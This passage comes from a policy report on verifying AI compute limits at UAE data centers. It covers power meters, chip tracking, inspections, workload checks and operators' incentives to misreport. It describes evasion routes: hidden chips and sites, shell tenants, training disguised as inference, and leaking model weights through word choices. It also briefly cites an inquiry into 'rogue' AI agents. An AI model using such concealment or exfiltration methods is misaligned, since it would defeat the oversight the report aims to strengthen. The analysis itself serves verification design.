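Suppose Microsoft declares 100,000 GB300s at one site, and the treaty body obtains the site's electricity readings. The chips come in racks of 72 that draw about 140 kilowatts each. Lenovo rates its version of the rack at 135 kilowatts, with peaks of up to 155, and the equipment maker Vertiv (2025) designed a power and cooling system for racks of up to 142. The declared racks would therefore draw about 194 megawatts (100,000 ÷ 72 × 140 kilowatts). Another 5,000 hidden chips would add about 10 megawatts.

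The meter also records the electricity for cooling and other equipment. Engineers describe this with an overhead factor, the site's total power divided by the power used for computing. If the factor rose from 1.18 to 1.25, it would add about 14 megawatts, more than the hidden chips would use.

| Situation | Chips | Overhead factor | Total power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest report | 100,000 | 1.18 | 229 MW |
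| 5,000 hidden chips | 105,000 | 1.18 | 241 MW |
| Honest report, more cooling | 100,000 | 1.25 | 243 MW |

If the reading rose from 229 to 241 megawatts, Microsoft could attribute the increase to the weather, and that might be true. NVIDIA says a data center in Ireland may need extra cooling only in the hottest part of the year, while one in Arizona may need it for much of the year. Abu Dhabi's summers would presumably raise the factor too. Inspectors could reduce this uncertainty by metering the computing equipment separately, but they would then need access to the building.

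The power each rack draws is also uncertain. Based on the figures above, a site drawing 245 megawatts could have anywhere from about 91,000 to 111,000 chips, even if every chip was working at full load. Schneider Electric's *7,536 kW, Tier III, IEC, Chilled Water, Liquid-cooled AI Clusters (NVIDIA GB300)* describes a hall for 3,456 chips. That works out at 157 kilowatts for every 72 chips, which may include power for networking and storage equipment.

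An operator can also run more chips on the same supply by limiting how much power each one uses. NVIDIA advertises a system that supports the GB300 and fits up to 40 percent more chips into a fixed amount of site power. That figure is the vendor's best case and depends on a suitable cooling design, but if it held in Abu Dhabi, a supply sized for 100,000 chips could serve up to 140,000. Chips that were switched off would not appear in the readings.

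Electricity data can still expose a large lie. If Microsoft declared 50,000 chips and ran 100,000, it would need about twice as much power as expected, and hot weather could not explain the difference.

Researchers disagree about how useful power monitoring is. Scher and colleagues rate it as very useful for international verification of clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. They argue that satellites can spot the transmission lines and that governments will share electricity data more readily than other intelligence. Koopmanschap and Barten are more doubtful, because a steady load of 10 megawatts could also belong to a factory, a large hospital or a cryptocurrency mine, and the US government has identified 137 such mines in the United States. They add that a cheat could avoid the grid by generating its own power.

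Part of the disagreement is about what the readings are for. Scher and colleagues would use them to choose places to visit, including aluminium smelters that someone might have converted into secret data centers. A reading would then only need to justify a visit, not give a chip count. The UAE has large smelters and desalination plants, so inspectors would have some innocent sites to rule out.

Abu Dhabi's state-controlled power companies could provide the electricity readings, so the treaty body would not need Microsoft's help. China would then have to trust the UAE's data or ask for its own meters.

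### Following the chips from the factory

Comparing Nvidia's sales records with operators' totals is far more precise than reading a meter, because a seller's invoices should list the exact number and model of chips sold.

Scher and colleagues rate supply-chain tracking as very useful for clusters as small as 16 H100-equivalents, which are far too small for a satellite to identify. They propose collecting several years of records from chip designers and from server makers such as Dell and Supermicro. International inspectors would check only samples of the records, which would protect some commercial secrets.

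Existing records do not identify the owners of many chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. They think further work could identify the owners of most of the rest, leaving roughly a million chips unaccounted for. They treat this number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but a cluster that large would be ten times the size of Microsoft's in the example. Knowing who owns a chip also does not show which building it is in. Epoch had located the facilities for only about 15 percent of the chips, although it was looking only for large sites.

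Tracking new chips would be easier because they pass through few companies. The Taiwanese firm TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that a system tracking every new chip from the factory to a monitored site would work with today's supply chain. Inspectors would then need to search only for hidden chips made before the system started.

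That conclusion is about technical feasibility, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not model how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. The most important seller in the Gulf is Nvidia, whose assurances Beijing has already questioned. China might trust Nvidia's sales figures more if they roughly matched the memory shipments reported by two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung.

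Baker and colleagues suggest also using the records of other suppliers, because data centers contain many specialised parts besides AI chips. Each Lenovo rack, for example, has nine switch trays, which connect the chips to each other. If Microsoft hid 5,000 chips in 70 of these racks, it would also have to hide the purchase of 630 switch trays. It could explain a few extra trays as spares, but probably not 630.

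Taiwan's customs figures for exports could also be compared with the UAE's figures for imports, and neither would depend on Microsoft. But customs categories usually group AI servers with other computers, and public totals are often a better guide to value than to the number of chips. The UAE also re-exports many electronics, so an import record does not prove that a server stayed in the country. Customs data would be most useful if both governments required importers and exporters to record serial numbers, which few governments do now.

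### Counting inside the building

Inspectors who can enter the site do not have to check every chip. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests that they choose a random sample of chips by serial number or another unique identifier, and that the operator give them access to it. The paper proposes this mainly to look for tampering, but the same sample could also help check a reported count.

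Suppose 1 percent of Microsoft's 100,000 declared chips are missing, or someone has swapped them for older ones. By the same calculation as for Russia's missiles, 300 random checks would have about a 95 percent chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of finding at least one of the 1,000 bad entries. Inspectors would need almost the same number of checks for a million chips, because the number depends on the share that is bad. If only 0.1 percent were bad, they would need about 3,000 checks.

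The inspectors must choose chips independently from the whole list. If they instead chose five racks and checked all 72 chips in each, they would make 360 checks. But if 14 entire racks of chips were missing, the inspectors would have only about a 5 percent chance of picking any of those racks. Choosing 300 individual chips would take them to about 270 different racks. This is more work, but the company could not defeat it by concentrating the missing chips in a few racks.

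One mismatch would not prove cheating, because technicians replace failed trays and the register may be slightly out of date. If repairs had made 0.2 percent of the entries in an honestly kept register wrong, 300 checks would find at least one error about 45 percent of the time. A short period for correcting honest mistakes would therefore be useful here too.

Reading the serial numbers could also be difficult. The GB300's chips sit under liquid-cooled plates, so inspectors would probably read the numbers through software. They would then have to trust the software, or take some trays apart to test it.

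None of these checks would find the 5,000 chips that Microsoft had never declared, because the inspectors draw their sample from the list of declared chips. Even if they checked all 100,000 serial numbers on the list, they could find every chip in its place and still miss the 5,000 running in the next row.

To find those chips, inspectors would have to sample racks in the building instead of entries on the list. If the 5,000 chips filled 70 of 1,459 racks, inspectors who picked racks at random from the floor plan would need to open about 61 to have a 95 percent chance of finding one of the 70. One person could also walk past every rack in about 24 hours, at a minute each.

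Both methods depend on access to every room, including those rented by other companies. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest checking that data centers do not contain hidden rooms. A host might agree to let inspectors examine Microsoft's listed racks but keep them out of a neighbouring hall. Inspectors could then check the declared chips very accurately but would have almost no way to check for undeclared ones.

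*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* recommends short-notice visits at random times. To move 5,000 chips out before a visit, a company would have to remove 1,250 trays of 29 kilograms each, or about 36 tonnes of equipment. It might manage that in a week but would struggle to do it unnoticed in a few hours. Scher and Thiergart would add cameras and jointly monitored exits to record what moved between inspections.

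Scher and Thiergart consider a chip registry and physical counts technically feasible in less than a year, but warn that the access required would be politically difficult. They estimate two to four years for chips that prove their location by answering signals from several servers. The response times would show roughly where a chip was, but someone who extracted its secret key could make another chip answer in its place. Like the random sample, this method would cover only chips that inspectors already knew about.

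### Finding sites that nobody declared

A cheat could avoid all these inspections by putting the 5,000 chips in another building. At an overhead factor of 1.18, they would draw about 11.5 megawatts, just above the level at which satellites seem reliable. But two sites with half the chips each would fall well below it.

Splitting up a cluster makes some jobs slower, because chips in different places exchange data more slowly. Scher and Thiergart think a government might accept this. They describe a forbidden training run on 100,000 H100s split across 20 sites, and argue that a state could afford it even if the split raised the cost by 30 percent. Each site would need about 6 megawatts. With GB300s, a site with the same computing power would need only about 2,000 chips and about 4 megawatts for computing.

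This is one reason Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings, although they think a search might work if the treaty covered only sites with more than 50,000 chips. Koopmanschap and Barten are more optimistic about ordinary sites, and consider them mostly detectable down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. But they cannot rule out an actively hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. A state that breaks a treaty would presumably try to hide its site, so the two papers' conclusions are closer than their headline numbers.

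The UAE's plan to spread its AI campus across the country would not necessarily make the sites hard to find. Even if the 5 gigawatts were divided among 50 locations, each would have 100 megawatts, ten times the level at which satellites seem to detect sites reliably. A secret cluster would be harder to find if the country also had many small data centers, because it would look like one more of them.

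Building underground would hide most of what satellites look for. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, sensors could pick up vibrations from pumps and compressors, but only if they were close to the site, and the builders could dampen the vibrations. Such sensors could help confirm a suspicion about a particular place but would be a poor way to search a whole country.

An underwater site would be harder still to find once it was running. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that such sites could technically support training runs on 100,000 H100-equivalents, though only under demanding conditions. They would be easiest to detect during construction, because few yards make the pressure vessels, and satellites can follow the ships that lay power cables. Repairs might also reveal them. Underground sites would be easier to maintain, and their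 builders could disguise the digging as mining or ordinary construction.

These findings support watching for construction before a treaty takes effect. A finished building may reveal little, but images taken during construction could show the excavation, power lines and delivery of cooling equipment. Scher and colleagues likewise want governments to gather intelligence on each other's clusters before the agreement they propose begins. In the Gulf, that would mean collecting images now, while the first large sites are still being built.

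## How far tenants and workloads can be known and checked

Inspectors could count every chip in Microsoft's Abu Dhabi data halls and still not know who used them or for what. A treaty body would rely on the operator far more for information about tenants and workloads than for chip counts. What the operator knows about them depends on what it rents out.

### What an operator sees of its tenants' work

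In a managed AI service, the operator runs the model and customers send it requests. The operator can record which account sent each request, which model answered and how many tokens it produced. It also knows that the service's chips were answering users, because it assigned them to that job. It might not keep the requests themselves, since some business customers insist that they not be stored.

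Customers who want to run their own software can rent virtual machines, each a share of a physical server that behaves like a separate computer. The operator knows how many chips the tenant rented, for how long, and how much data went in and out. The operator's software runs underneath the tenant's, so it could often look inside the virtual machine, but its contracts usually forbid this.

The largest tenants may rent whole servers. The operator then supplies power, cooling and network connections and replaces broken parts, but it may have no software on the machines, in which case it can only measure them from outside.

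This is awkward for a treaty because developers that train very large models need thousands of chips and close control over them, so they will usually want whole servers. The operator may therefore know very little about a developer training one of the world's most capable models, even if it knows a lot about someone who uses Copilot.

Encryption further limits what an operator can report. If a tenant holds the only key to its files, the operator can report their size but not their contents. A chip normally has to decrypt data before working on it, but a security feature called Confidential Computing can protect the data even then. Baker and colleagues note that this feature is more commonly used to let customers run jobs on rented computers without exposing them to the cloud company. An operator could therefore file an honest report that left most of the workload entry blank.

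### The name on the account

Suppose a company in Dubai rents 4,000 chips from Microsoft. Microsoft checks that the company is registered, that its directors exist and that it pays its bills. If the company resells the capacity to a developer in another country, Microsoft's tenant list would still be correct but would omit the developer using the chips. Such a list would also have omitted the Chinese developer that rented servers in Malaysia through a local entity.

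A treaty could require resellers to name any customer above a certain size. A developer might respond by opening ten accounts for 400 chips each, under ten company names. The operator could detect this because chips working on the same training run have to exchange a lot of data. If ten supposedly unrelated tenants constantly send each other traffic, they are probably one tenant. This check would not work if the developer rented from several operators, each of which saw only its own part.

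Proposals for AI agreements have rarely addressed this problem. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include on-site inspectors, but only two include "know your customer" checks by companies that rent out computing.

### Telling training from answering users

An operator that can't see a tenant's software may still be able to guess what it does. In training, thousands of chips work on the same step, then exchange corrections to the model before starting the next. Their power use tends to rise and fall together, day and night, for weeks. Chips that answer users work in smaller groups and are usually less busy when those users are asleep.

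The difference in network traffic between training and answering queries is larger. A model with 100 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, might produce 200 gigabytes of corrections at every training step. If 128 chips answering queries each produced 1,000 tokens a second, at about four bytes of text per token, together they would send out about half a megabyte a second. At that rate, sending the corrections from one training step out of the group would take four and a half days.

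Scher and Thiergart consider this difference especially promising. They suggest connecting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links within each group and a very slow link to everything else. Each group could still process users' requests but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need to examine the cables and monitor the site, but they would not need to read any code. The equipment would need only minor changes.

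The limit would need a wide margin, because developers keep finding ways to train with less communication. If a developer exchanged corrections a hundredth as often and compressed them to a hundredth of their size, the average delay per step would fall from four and a half days to about 39 seconds, which a patient government might accept.

A tenant could more easily fool a check that relies on power readings alone, by keeping its chips busy at night with pointless calculations or mixing a little training into a service that answers users. Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024 that classifying workloads by power use would probably be difficult if a state was trying to hide something, though temporary access to the code would help. Researchers are now working on harder tests. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses measurements of the electric current drawn by an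 Nvidia H200, and cites recordings that include training hidden in a service declared to be answering users. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) also looks at physical signals that equipment gives off as it works. A treaty body would want to see such methods work in a full data hall while someone actively tries to defeat them.

Some training also looks like answering users. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, a program scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to favour the better ones. Most of the chips may spend most of their time generating answers. An operator who looked only at the power readings could honestly report this work as running a chatbot, so a treaty would have to specify whether it counts as training or as answering users.

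### Who could attest to what at Stargate UAE

OpenAI will presumably be both an operator and the main user of Stargate UAE. It and Oracle, the other operator, have not published in detail how they will divide the work. If Oracle ran the hardware and gave OpenAI whole servers, the two companies would probably know different things, as set out below.

| Company | Could attest from its own records | Would have to learn from others |
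|---|---|---|
| G42, through Khazna | Power and cooling in each hall, and who entered the site | Working chips, tenants and workloads |
| Oracle | Chips installed and working, hours assigned to OpenAI, volume of network traffic | What OpenAI ran |
| OpenAI | Its models, its training runs and its own customers' accounts | What other tenants ran |

OpenAI's report would be the most informative but the least independent, because OpenAI would be describing its own training runs, the activity that the treaty was meant to limit. When Microsoft reports on a games company that rents its chips, the report at least comes from someone other than the user.

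The tenant entry would also depend on who filled it in. Oracle might list one tenant, OpenAI, while OpenAI could list millions of people and companies, perhaps including Emirati government agencies. The treaty would have to define "tenant" as either the company that rents the servers or the people and organizations that use the models on them.

Oracle's records could still limit what OpenAI could hide. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting, in which a data center keeps a register of what its chips did, lets others verify it, and shows that the remaining chip-hours are too few for a violation. A site with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If OpenAI accounted for 65 million of them and said the chips were idle or under repair for the rest, 7 million would remain unverified.

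A GB300 might manage about 10¹⁵ operations a second in real training, which is 40 percent of its advertised 16-bit speed without sparsity. Seven million chip-hours would then allow about 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations. The accounts would have to explain all but about 2,800 of the 72 million chip-hours, or 99.996 percent, to rule out a single hidden run at the MIRI draft's reporting limit of 10²² operations.

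A higher limit would make the method more practical. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 28 million chip-hours, so OpenAI could not fit one into a single month's unexplained hours. But it could fit one into four months' worth, so inspectors would have to add up the unexplained hours over time. They could also ask Khazna for power readings, since idle chips draw much less electricity than busy ones.

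### Microsoft and the Israeli military

In 2025 Microsoft had to find out what one of its customers, the Israeli military, was doing. A treaty would require something similar of Microsoft in Abu Dhabi. In the Israeli case, Microsoft at least knew who its tenant was.

The Guardian and other outlets reported in January that the Israeli military relied on Microsoft's technology during the war in Gaza. Microsoft reviewed the relationship and hired an outside firm to do more fact-finding. Microsoft (2025) announced the results on 15 May, in a blog post that Biesecker, Burke and Mednick (2025) describe as unsigned. After interviewing dozens of employees and assessing documents, the company said it had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza or that the Israeli defence ministry had broken its terms of service.

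On 6 August, journalists reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence agency, had been storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls in a separate area of Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The system had been running since 2022, according to The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’*. Leaked files suggested that Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio, although some may have belonged to other units.

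Microsoft told the newspaper that it had "no information" about the kind of data the unit stored. But an Israeli intelligence source said executives at Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary could easily guess, because they had heard the unit was running out of space for audio files, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*. The Israeli military denied that Microsoft had worked with it on storing or processing data.

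Three days later, The Guardian's *Microsoft investigates Israeli military’s use of Azure cloud storage* (2025) reported that the May review had relied partly on assurances from staff in Israel. Executives in the United States could not verify some of what those employees had told them. Several employees who managed projects with Unit 8200 had served in it or were still reservists.

Microsoft opened a second review on 15 August, led by the law firm Covington & Burling. In *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (2025), Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees on 25 September that the review had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's reporting, including the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft had therefore disabled some services to a unit of the ministry. By then, Unit 8200 appears to have already moved the recordings out of the Netherlands,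 within days of the first article, according to the Irish Examiner's *Microsoft blocks Israel’s use of its technology in mass surveillance of Palestinians*.

Microsoft said in May that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the Israeli government did on other companies' clouds. It also never opened the files in Azure, which Smith attributed to the company's privacy commitments to customers rather than to any technical barrier. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up*, which closed the matter in June 2026, confirms that the outside investigators did not open the files either.

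But the evidence that changed Microsoft's conclusion came from its own business records, and the company found it in less than six weeks once it had a specific allegation to check. Some of those records presumably existed in May, because the storage system had been running since 2022. In its first review, Microsoft had mainly asked whether anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. It had apparently not looked for a military customer storing an unusual amount of data in Europe.

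An operator that attests to finding "no evidence" of forbidden training could be mistaken without lying. The treaty body would need to know which records the operator searched and what it searched for. It would learn more from a list of every tenant that used over 1,000 chips for more than a month.

Baker and colleagues suggest that if a cloud company's customer breaks the rules, the company's failure to report it could indicate complicity. The Microsoft case complicates this idea because local staff may have known things that headquarters did not. The inquiry looked at whether some employees in Tel Aviv felt torn between the company and the military, according to Davies and Abraham (2026), in *Microsoft to tighten human rights measures after inquiry into Israel’s use*. Microsoft has since promised to review how it oversees employees with security clearances from foreign governments. An executive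 in the United States who signed a report on Abu Dhabi would also depend on local staff, some of whom might have clearances that stopped them from answering the executive's questions.

### Six ways to check a workload report

If operators can miss this much about a known customer, outsiders need some way to test the operators' reports. Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. They think states could eventually use any one to verify compliance, but would be safer combining several. The readiness column is a rough judgement for late 2026.

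| Layer | Evidence | Readiness | What both sides must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Signed records of what each chip ran | Basic versions exist but are probably hackable | The chip's designer and its keys |
| Network taps | Records of data passing between chips | Designs and early research | The taps |
| Analog sensors | Power readings, combined with re-running some jobs | Early research | The sensors and the computers that re-run the jobs |
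| Whistleblower programmes | Reports from staff | Could start soon | That staff can speak safely |
| Interviews | Answers from staff | Could start soon | That staff are not all lying |
| National intelligence | Informants, hacking and intercepted messages | Already in use | The agency that presents the evidence |

Chip attestation belongs to the first layer. It relies on secure boot, which is meant to ensure that a chip runs only approved system software. That software could record each job and sign the record with a private key stored in the chip, producing a certificate. The certificate could confirm, for example, that a particular model came from particular code and data. If the chip could not run without the approved software, the operator could not simply skip the certificate for a forbidden job.

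Nvidia, Google and Huawei are among the companies that have built or announced versions of Confidential Computing, and the UK AI Security Institute has used it in a pilot with Anthropic to run confidential safety tests. But Baker and colleagues expect a capable state could hack current versions. The chip's designer also usually decides which software is approved. It may be possible to transfer that authority to a verifier that both sides choose, but China would still have to check that Nvidia had not kept a backdoor.

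Network taps do not require trust in the chip, but both sides would have to trust the recording device or be able to monitor it. Cankaya and colleagues propose taps on a cluster's outside connections. These would make it hard to get a secretly trained model out of the building, but would not prevent the training on their own. Further taps between the chips could capture the data used in training.

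A dishonest operator might smuggle a model out inside ordinary answers, for instance by choosing between two equally good words to signal a 0 or a 1. At a site where 100,000 chips each produced 1,000 tokens a second, one hidden bit per token would leak a 200-gigabyte model in about four and a half hours. A recording of the answers would contain the whole model, but an auditor might see only normal conversations.

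Re-running the work is one way to catch this. The operator gives an auditor the model, the software settings and the original requests, and the auditor re-runs a random sample to see whether the answers match. Exact matches have been hard to get because computers round their calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit, and sometimes the next word the model produces. If auditors have to accept approximate matches, a dishonest operator can hide some cheating within the allowed margin.

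*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) shows that an auditor may be able to reproduce a model's output exactly, given enough information about the original setup and provided the software avoids certain operations. Cankaya did this on several kinds of Nvidia chip by using software to imitate the rounding of the original chip. The rounding errors could then help to show which software and hardware the operator had really used. This is probably the most encouraging recent result for checking the answers a model gives users. It does not cover training, and an auditor would need a similar program for Huawei's chips to check a Chinese cluster.

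As with serial numbers, auditors cannot find an undeclared job by randomly sampling the declared ones. They would also need compute accounting to show that no chip time was available to run one.

Both sides also need somewhere to do the re-running. OpenAI would not send its models to a computer in Beijing, and China would not trust a result from a computer that OpenAI controlled. The proposed solution is a small cluster that both sides help to secure. It would take in large amounts of confidential data and release only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail". The two governments would have to agree on the chips, the software and the guards. Scher and Thiergart call such shared infrastructure "a tall order" and want work on it to start early. In 2025, Baker and colleagues still listed it as something to build.

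Inspectors can interview staff without any new technology. They could ask an Oracle technician which halls OpenAI used in March, ask a colleague the same question separately, and compare the answers with the access logs. Interviews are less reliable when staff lie well or know little. Microsoft's first review included dozens of interviews but missed the stored phone calls, although inspectors with a specific allegation might have done better.

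If none of these methods gives enough confidence, inspectors can switch the chips off and check that they stay off. Koopmanschap and Barten count on this as a last resort, and it would be technically simple in a large data center. At Stargate UAE, the threat would be hard to carry out because a shutdown could also cut off hospitals, companies and government offices that had done nothing wrong.

### Who would believe G42's token tracking

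G42's plan to track computing token by token could help with compute accounting. As a rough rule, a model uses two operations per parameter for each token when answering a user, and six when training. For a model with 100 billion parameters, a trillion tokens would take about 2 × 10²³ operations for answering and 6 × 10²³ for training. An accurate log that gave the model's size and marked each token as training or answering would therefore account for much of the site's computing.

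If G42 used its own cryptographic key to sign each log entry, outsiders could confirm that nobody had changed the entry since, but they could not tell whether G42 had left out a hall full of chips or recorded a training run as chatbot use.

G42 has not said who would hold the keys or whether foreign inspectors could examine the equipment. Washington's guidance on the secure environment where the chips will run gives American officials reason to trust the system. American allies might accept the results because they already rely on Washington's judgement, and some commercial customers might like them too. Washington's involvement also gives Beijing reason to suspect the system, and the plan as announced offers China almost nothing it could check for itself.

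G42 could let inspectors check its log of jobs without publishing its customers' data. Every day it could send the treaty body a hash of the complete log. Inspectors could later choose a day, compare that day's log with the hash, and re-run a random sample of the jobs at a facility both sides trusted. G42 would then have to decide what to claim before it knew what inspectors would check. Inspectors would still need to enter the building to confirm that the log covered every chip.

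### What tenants could lose

The secrets in a good workload report are much more valuable than those in a list of buildings. Baker and colleagues point out that a full declaration of how an AI developer used its chips would include its models and methods, which a competitor could use directly. The finished model is the easiest to steal, because a 200-gigabyte file fits on a pocket-sized drive. Every tap, log and shared facility adds another opportunity for theft.

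A trusted cluster reduces the risk by limiting the information that leaves it. If each test returned only "pass" or "fail", a spy would need about 1.6 trillion tests to extract a 200-gigabyte model one bit at a time. But the MIRI draft would require the treaty body to pass developers' code to Washington and Beijing, which few developers would allow. A workable treaty would probably have to keep most workload data out of the treaty body's files.

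Ordinary tenants have secrets too. A bank might not want its rivals to know that it had rented 2,000 chips for six months. The operator could give each tenant a code number and reveal the name only if inspectors found a problem. This would protect the bank but make it harder for China to notice if a tenant was a front for somebody else.

Government customers are the hardest case. If the treaty exempted their work, a government could hide a forbidden training run by calling it classified. Without an exemption, the operators might have to break either the treaty or their own countries' secrecy laws.

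Limiting the connections between chips might be the best compromise. Inspectors could count the chips in a classified hall when it opened, confirm that each group of 128 had only a slow link to the others, and seal the cables. The government could then use the chips to answer its officials' questions without revealing the questions. It would have to give up large training runs in that hall and let foreign inspectors return occasionally to check the seals.

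## Whether the operators' commercial interests distort their reports

Microsoft, Oracle and OpenAI all have money at stake in the UAE, and each could gain from some kinds of false report. But the known problems with Microsoft's and OpenAI's reports to governments have so far mostly been omissions and delays, which a treaty would have to treat differently from lies.

### What each company has at stake

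Microsoft plans to spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029. Microsoft says about $10.1 billion of this is capital spending on data centers and other cloud infrastructure, and about $3.6 billion covers local running costs. The remaining $1.5 billion bought a minority stake in G42 in 2024 and a seat on its board for Brad Smith, Microsoft's president (Microsoft, 2024).

Microsoft therefore part-owns G42, whose subsidiary Khazna houses some of Microsoft's chips. If a Microsoft technician noticed that G42 had more chips in the next hall than it had declared, reporting this would hurt Microsoft's investment and embarrass a company that Smith helps to direct. Smith has also publicly supported G42. Shortly before G42's chip approval in November 2025, he said "the day should come" when G42 got its own licences, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for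 Emirati access* (2025).

Oracle's stake is harder to measure, because it appears not to have published what it expects to earn from Stargate UAE. If OpenAI rents most of the cluster, Oracle will depend on a single customer there and have little reason to question it closely. Oracle also has Emirati ties in the United States, where MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, was one of the initial investors in the American Stargate project alongside Oracle, OpenAI and SoftBank, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

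OpenAI both sells to Abu Dhabi and raises money there. On 2 November 2026 ADNOC, the state oil company, signed a multi-year partnership with OpenAI and G42. Gulf News' *ADNOC tasks OpenAI agents with valuing every oil barrel* reports that OpenAI's models will help ADNOC plan its oil fields and estimate the value of each barrel before pumping it. More than 40,000 ADNOC employees already had access to ChatGPT. The Tribune's *ADNOC signs landmark partnership with OpenAI and G42* reports that the deal was one of four OpenAI reached with Abu Dhabi organisations, and that OpenAI's models will run on computers inside the UAE. ADNOC could therefore appear in a declaration as a tenant.

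MGX co-led OpenAI's $122 billion funding round in March 2026, according to NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund*. It was MGX's fifth follow-on investment in the company, according to Sharjah 24's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026). Sheikh Tahnoon, the national security adviser who chairs G42, also chairs MGX, whose holdings include Khazna (Khaleej Times' *Abu Dhabi’s MGX raises Dh180 billion from institutional, elite investors* (2026)). MGX has therefore invested in both OpenAI and Khazna, the developer of OpenAI's Abu Dhabi site.

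In October, MGX and other Emirati funds were discussing an investment of up to $10 billion in OpenAI's next round, according to Ludlow, Torrence and colleagues in *OpenAI in talks with UAE funds, BlackRock for $30 billion funding round*. At the proposed valuation of about $1.4 trillion, $10 billion would buy about 0.7 percent of the company but provide a third of the $30 billion OpenAI was trying to raise.

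If a treaty limited computing or training, these interests would probably push the companies' reports in the following directions.

| Company | Chips | Tenants | Workloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Understate, to rent out more than the limit allows | Leave out customers who want secrecy or whom it should have refused | Avoid looking closely at customers' work |
| Oracle | Understate, for the same reason | List OpenAI and go no further | Accept OpenAI's description |
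| OpenAI | Understate, to keep more chips for its own use | Leave out government customers | Describe training as answering users |

The rules could also reverse some of these incentives. If the treaty based each company's quota on the chips it had on the first day, companies would have a reason to overstate their first count. Private contracts can give companies a reason to count every chip. If Oracle charged OpenAI by the chip, it would want to bill for every one, even if it reported fewer to the treaty body. Inspectors who could see the invoices could check the report against them.

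A limit on computing power in the UAE would give the Emirati government and the operators the same reason to underreport the number of chips. If both reported 20,000, their agreement would be weaker evidence than it looked.

### When hiding chips pays

In a simple model, a company profits from misreporting when the gain exceeds the chance of detection multiplied by the loss if caught. If hiding chips earns $100 million and the company has a 10 percent chance of being caught, honest reporting is the better choice only if the loss would exceed $1 billion.

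Suppose an operator hides 5,000 chips and rents them out for a year. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on a review of its AI agents' past behaviour, using about 7,000 AI chips, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. That suggests a rough current price of $3 per chip per hour. OpenAI did not specify the type of chip, and a smaller customer would probably pay more, so the table also shows the result for twice that price.

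| Rent per chip-hour | Rent from 5,000 chips in a year | Loss needed at a 5% chance of detection | Loss needed at a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | $131 million | $2.6 billion | $263 million |
| $6 | $263 million | $5.3 billion | $526 million |

These figures would be accurate only if all the rent were profit and the chips were never idle. The real gain would be smaller, since the operator also has to pay for electricity and staff.

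Raising the chance of detection from 5 percent to 50 percent may take little extra inspection. In the earlier example, the 5,000 hidden chips filled 70 of the building's 1,459 racks. Inspectors would have about a 5 percent chance of finding some of them if they opened one rack at random, and about a 50 percent chance if they opened 14. Opening 13 more racks would therefore deter cheating as much as making the penalty ten times larger.

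Fines may be the smallest part of the loss. With a 50 percent chance of detection, a $252 million fine, the amount BIS charged Applied Materials, would have an expected cost of $126 million, slightly less than a year's rent at $3 an hour. With a 5 percent chance, the expected cost would be less than $13 million.

Losing access to chips would be far worse. In November 2025 Smith told Semafor that Microsoft had nearly run out of computing capacity in the UAE when it received its licences. If BIS took Microsoft off its list of approved recipients, the company could not easily expand or upgrade its Emirati data centers. Even a 5 percent chance of losing the whole $10.1 billion of capital spending would have an expected cost of about $505 million, nearly four times the rent. The $10.1 billion is certainly too high an estimate of the loss, because the existing chips would still work.

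But the US government could also benefit from the undercount. If it withdrew access in only one in ten cases where inspectors caught the company, the expected cost would fall to about $50 million, and hiding the chips would be profitable again. Any treaty that leaves the most serious penalty to the operator's home state has this problem.

A company could also lose customers and government contracts, and its share price might fall. Microsoft was worth about $3.85 trillion in November 2025, so a lasting fall of 0.1 percent would cost its shareholders more than the $2.6 billion in the table. But nobody can predict such a fall reliably, and investors might not care much about 5,000 chips in Abu Dhabi.

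The model is less reassuring about OpenAI, because a developer can gain much more from hidden chips than they would earn in rent. Five thousand GB300s could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations in a year, enough for a large training run. If the resulting model raised OpenAI's $1.4 trillion valuation by 0.1 percent, the gain would be $1.4 billion. To deter OpenAI, the loss from being caught would have to exceed $28 billion at a 5 percent chance of detection, or $2.8 billion at 50 percent. The 0.1 percent is only an illustration, but the example suggests that a penalty large enough to deter a landlord might not deter its tenant.

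The model also treats each company as a single person. A manager in Abu Dhabi whose bonus depended on local revenue might gain from hiding chips even if the company as a whole would lose. But the executive who signed the report could face prison under US false-statement law, while most of the money gained by hiding chips would go to shareholders.

### What Microsoft left out of a security plan

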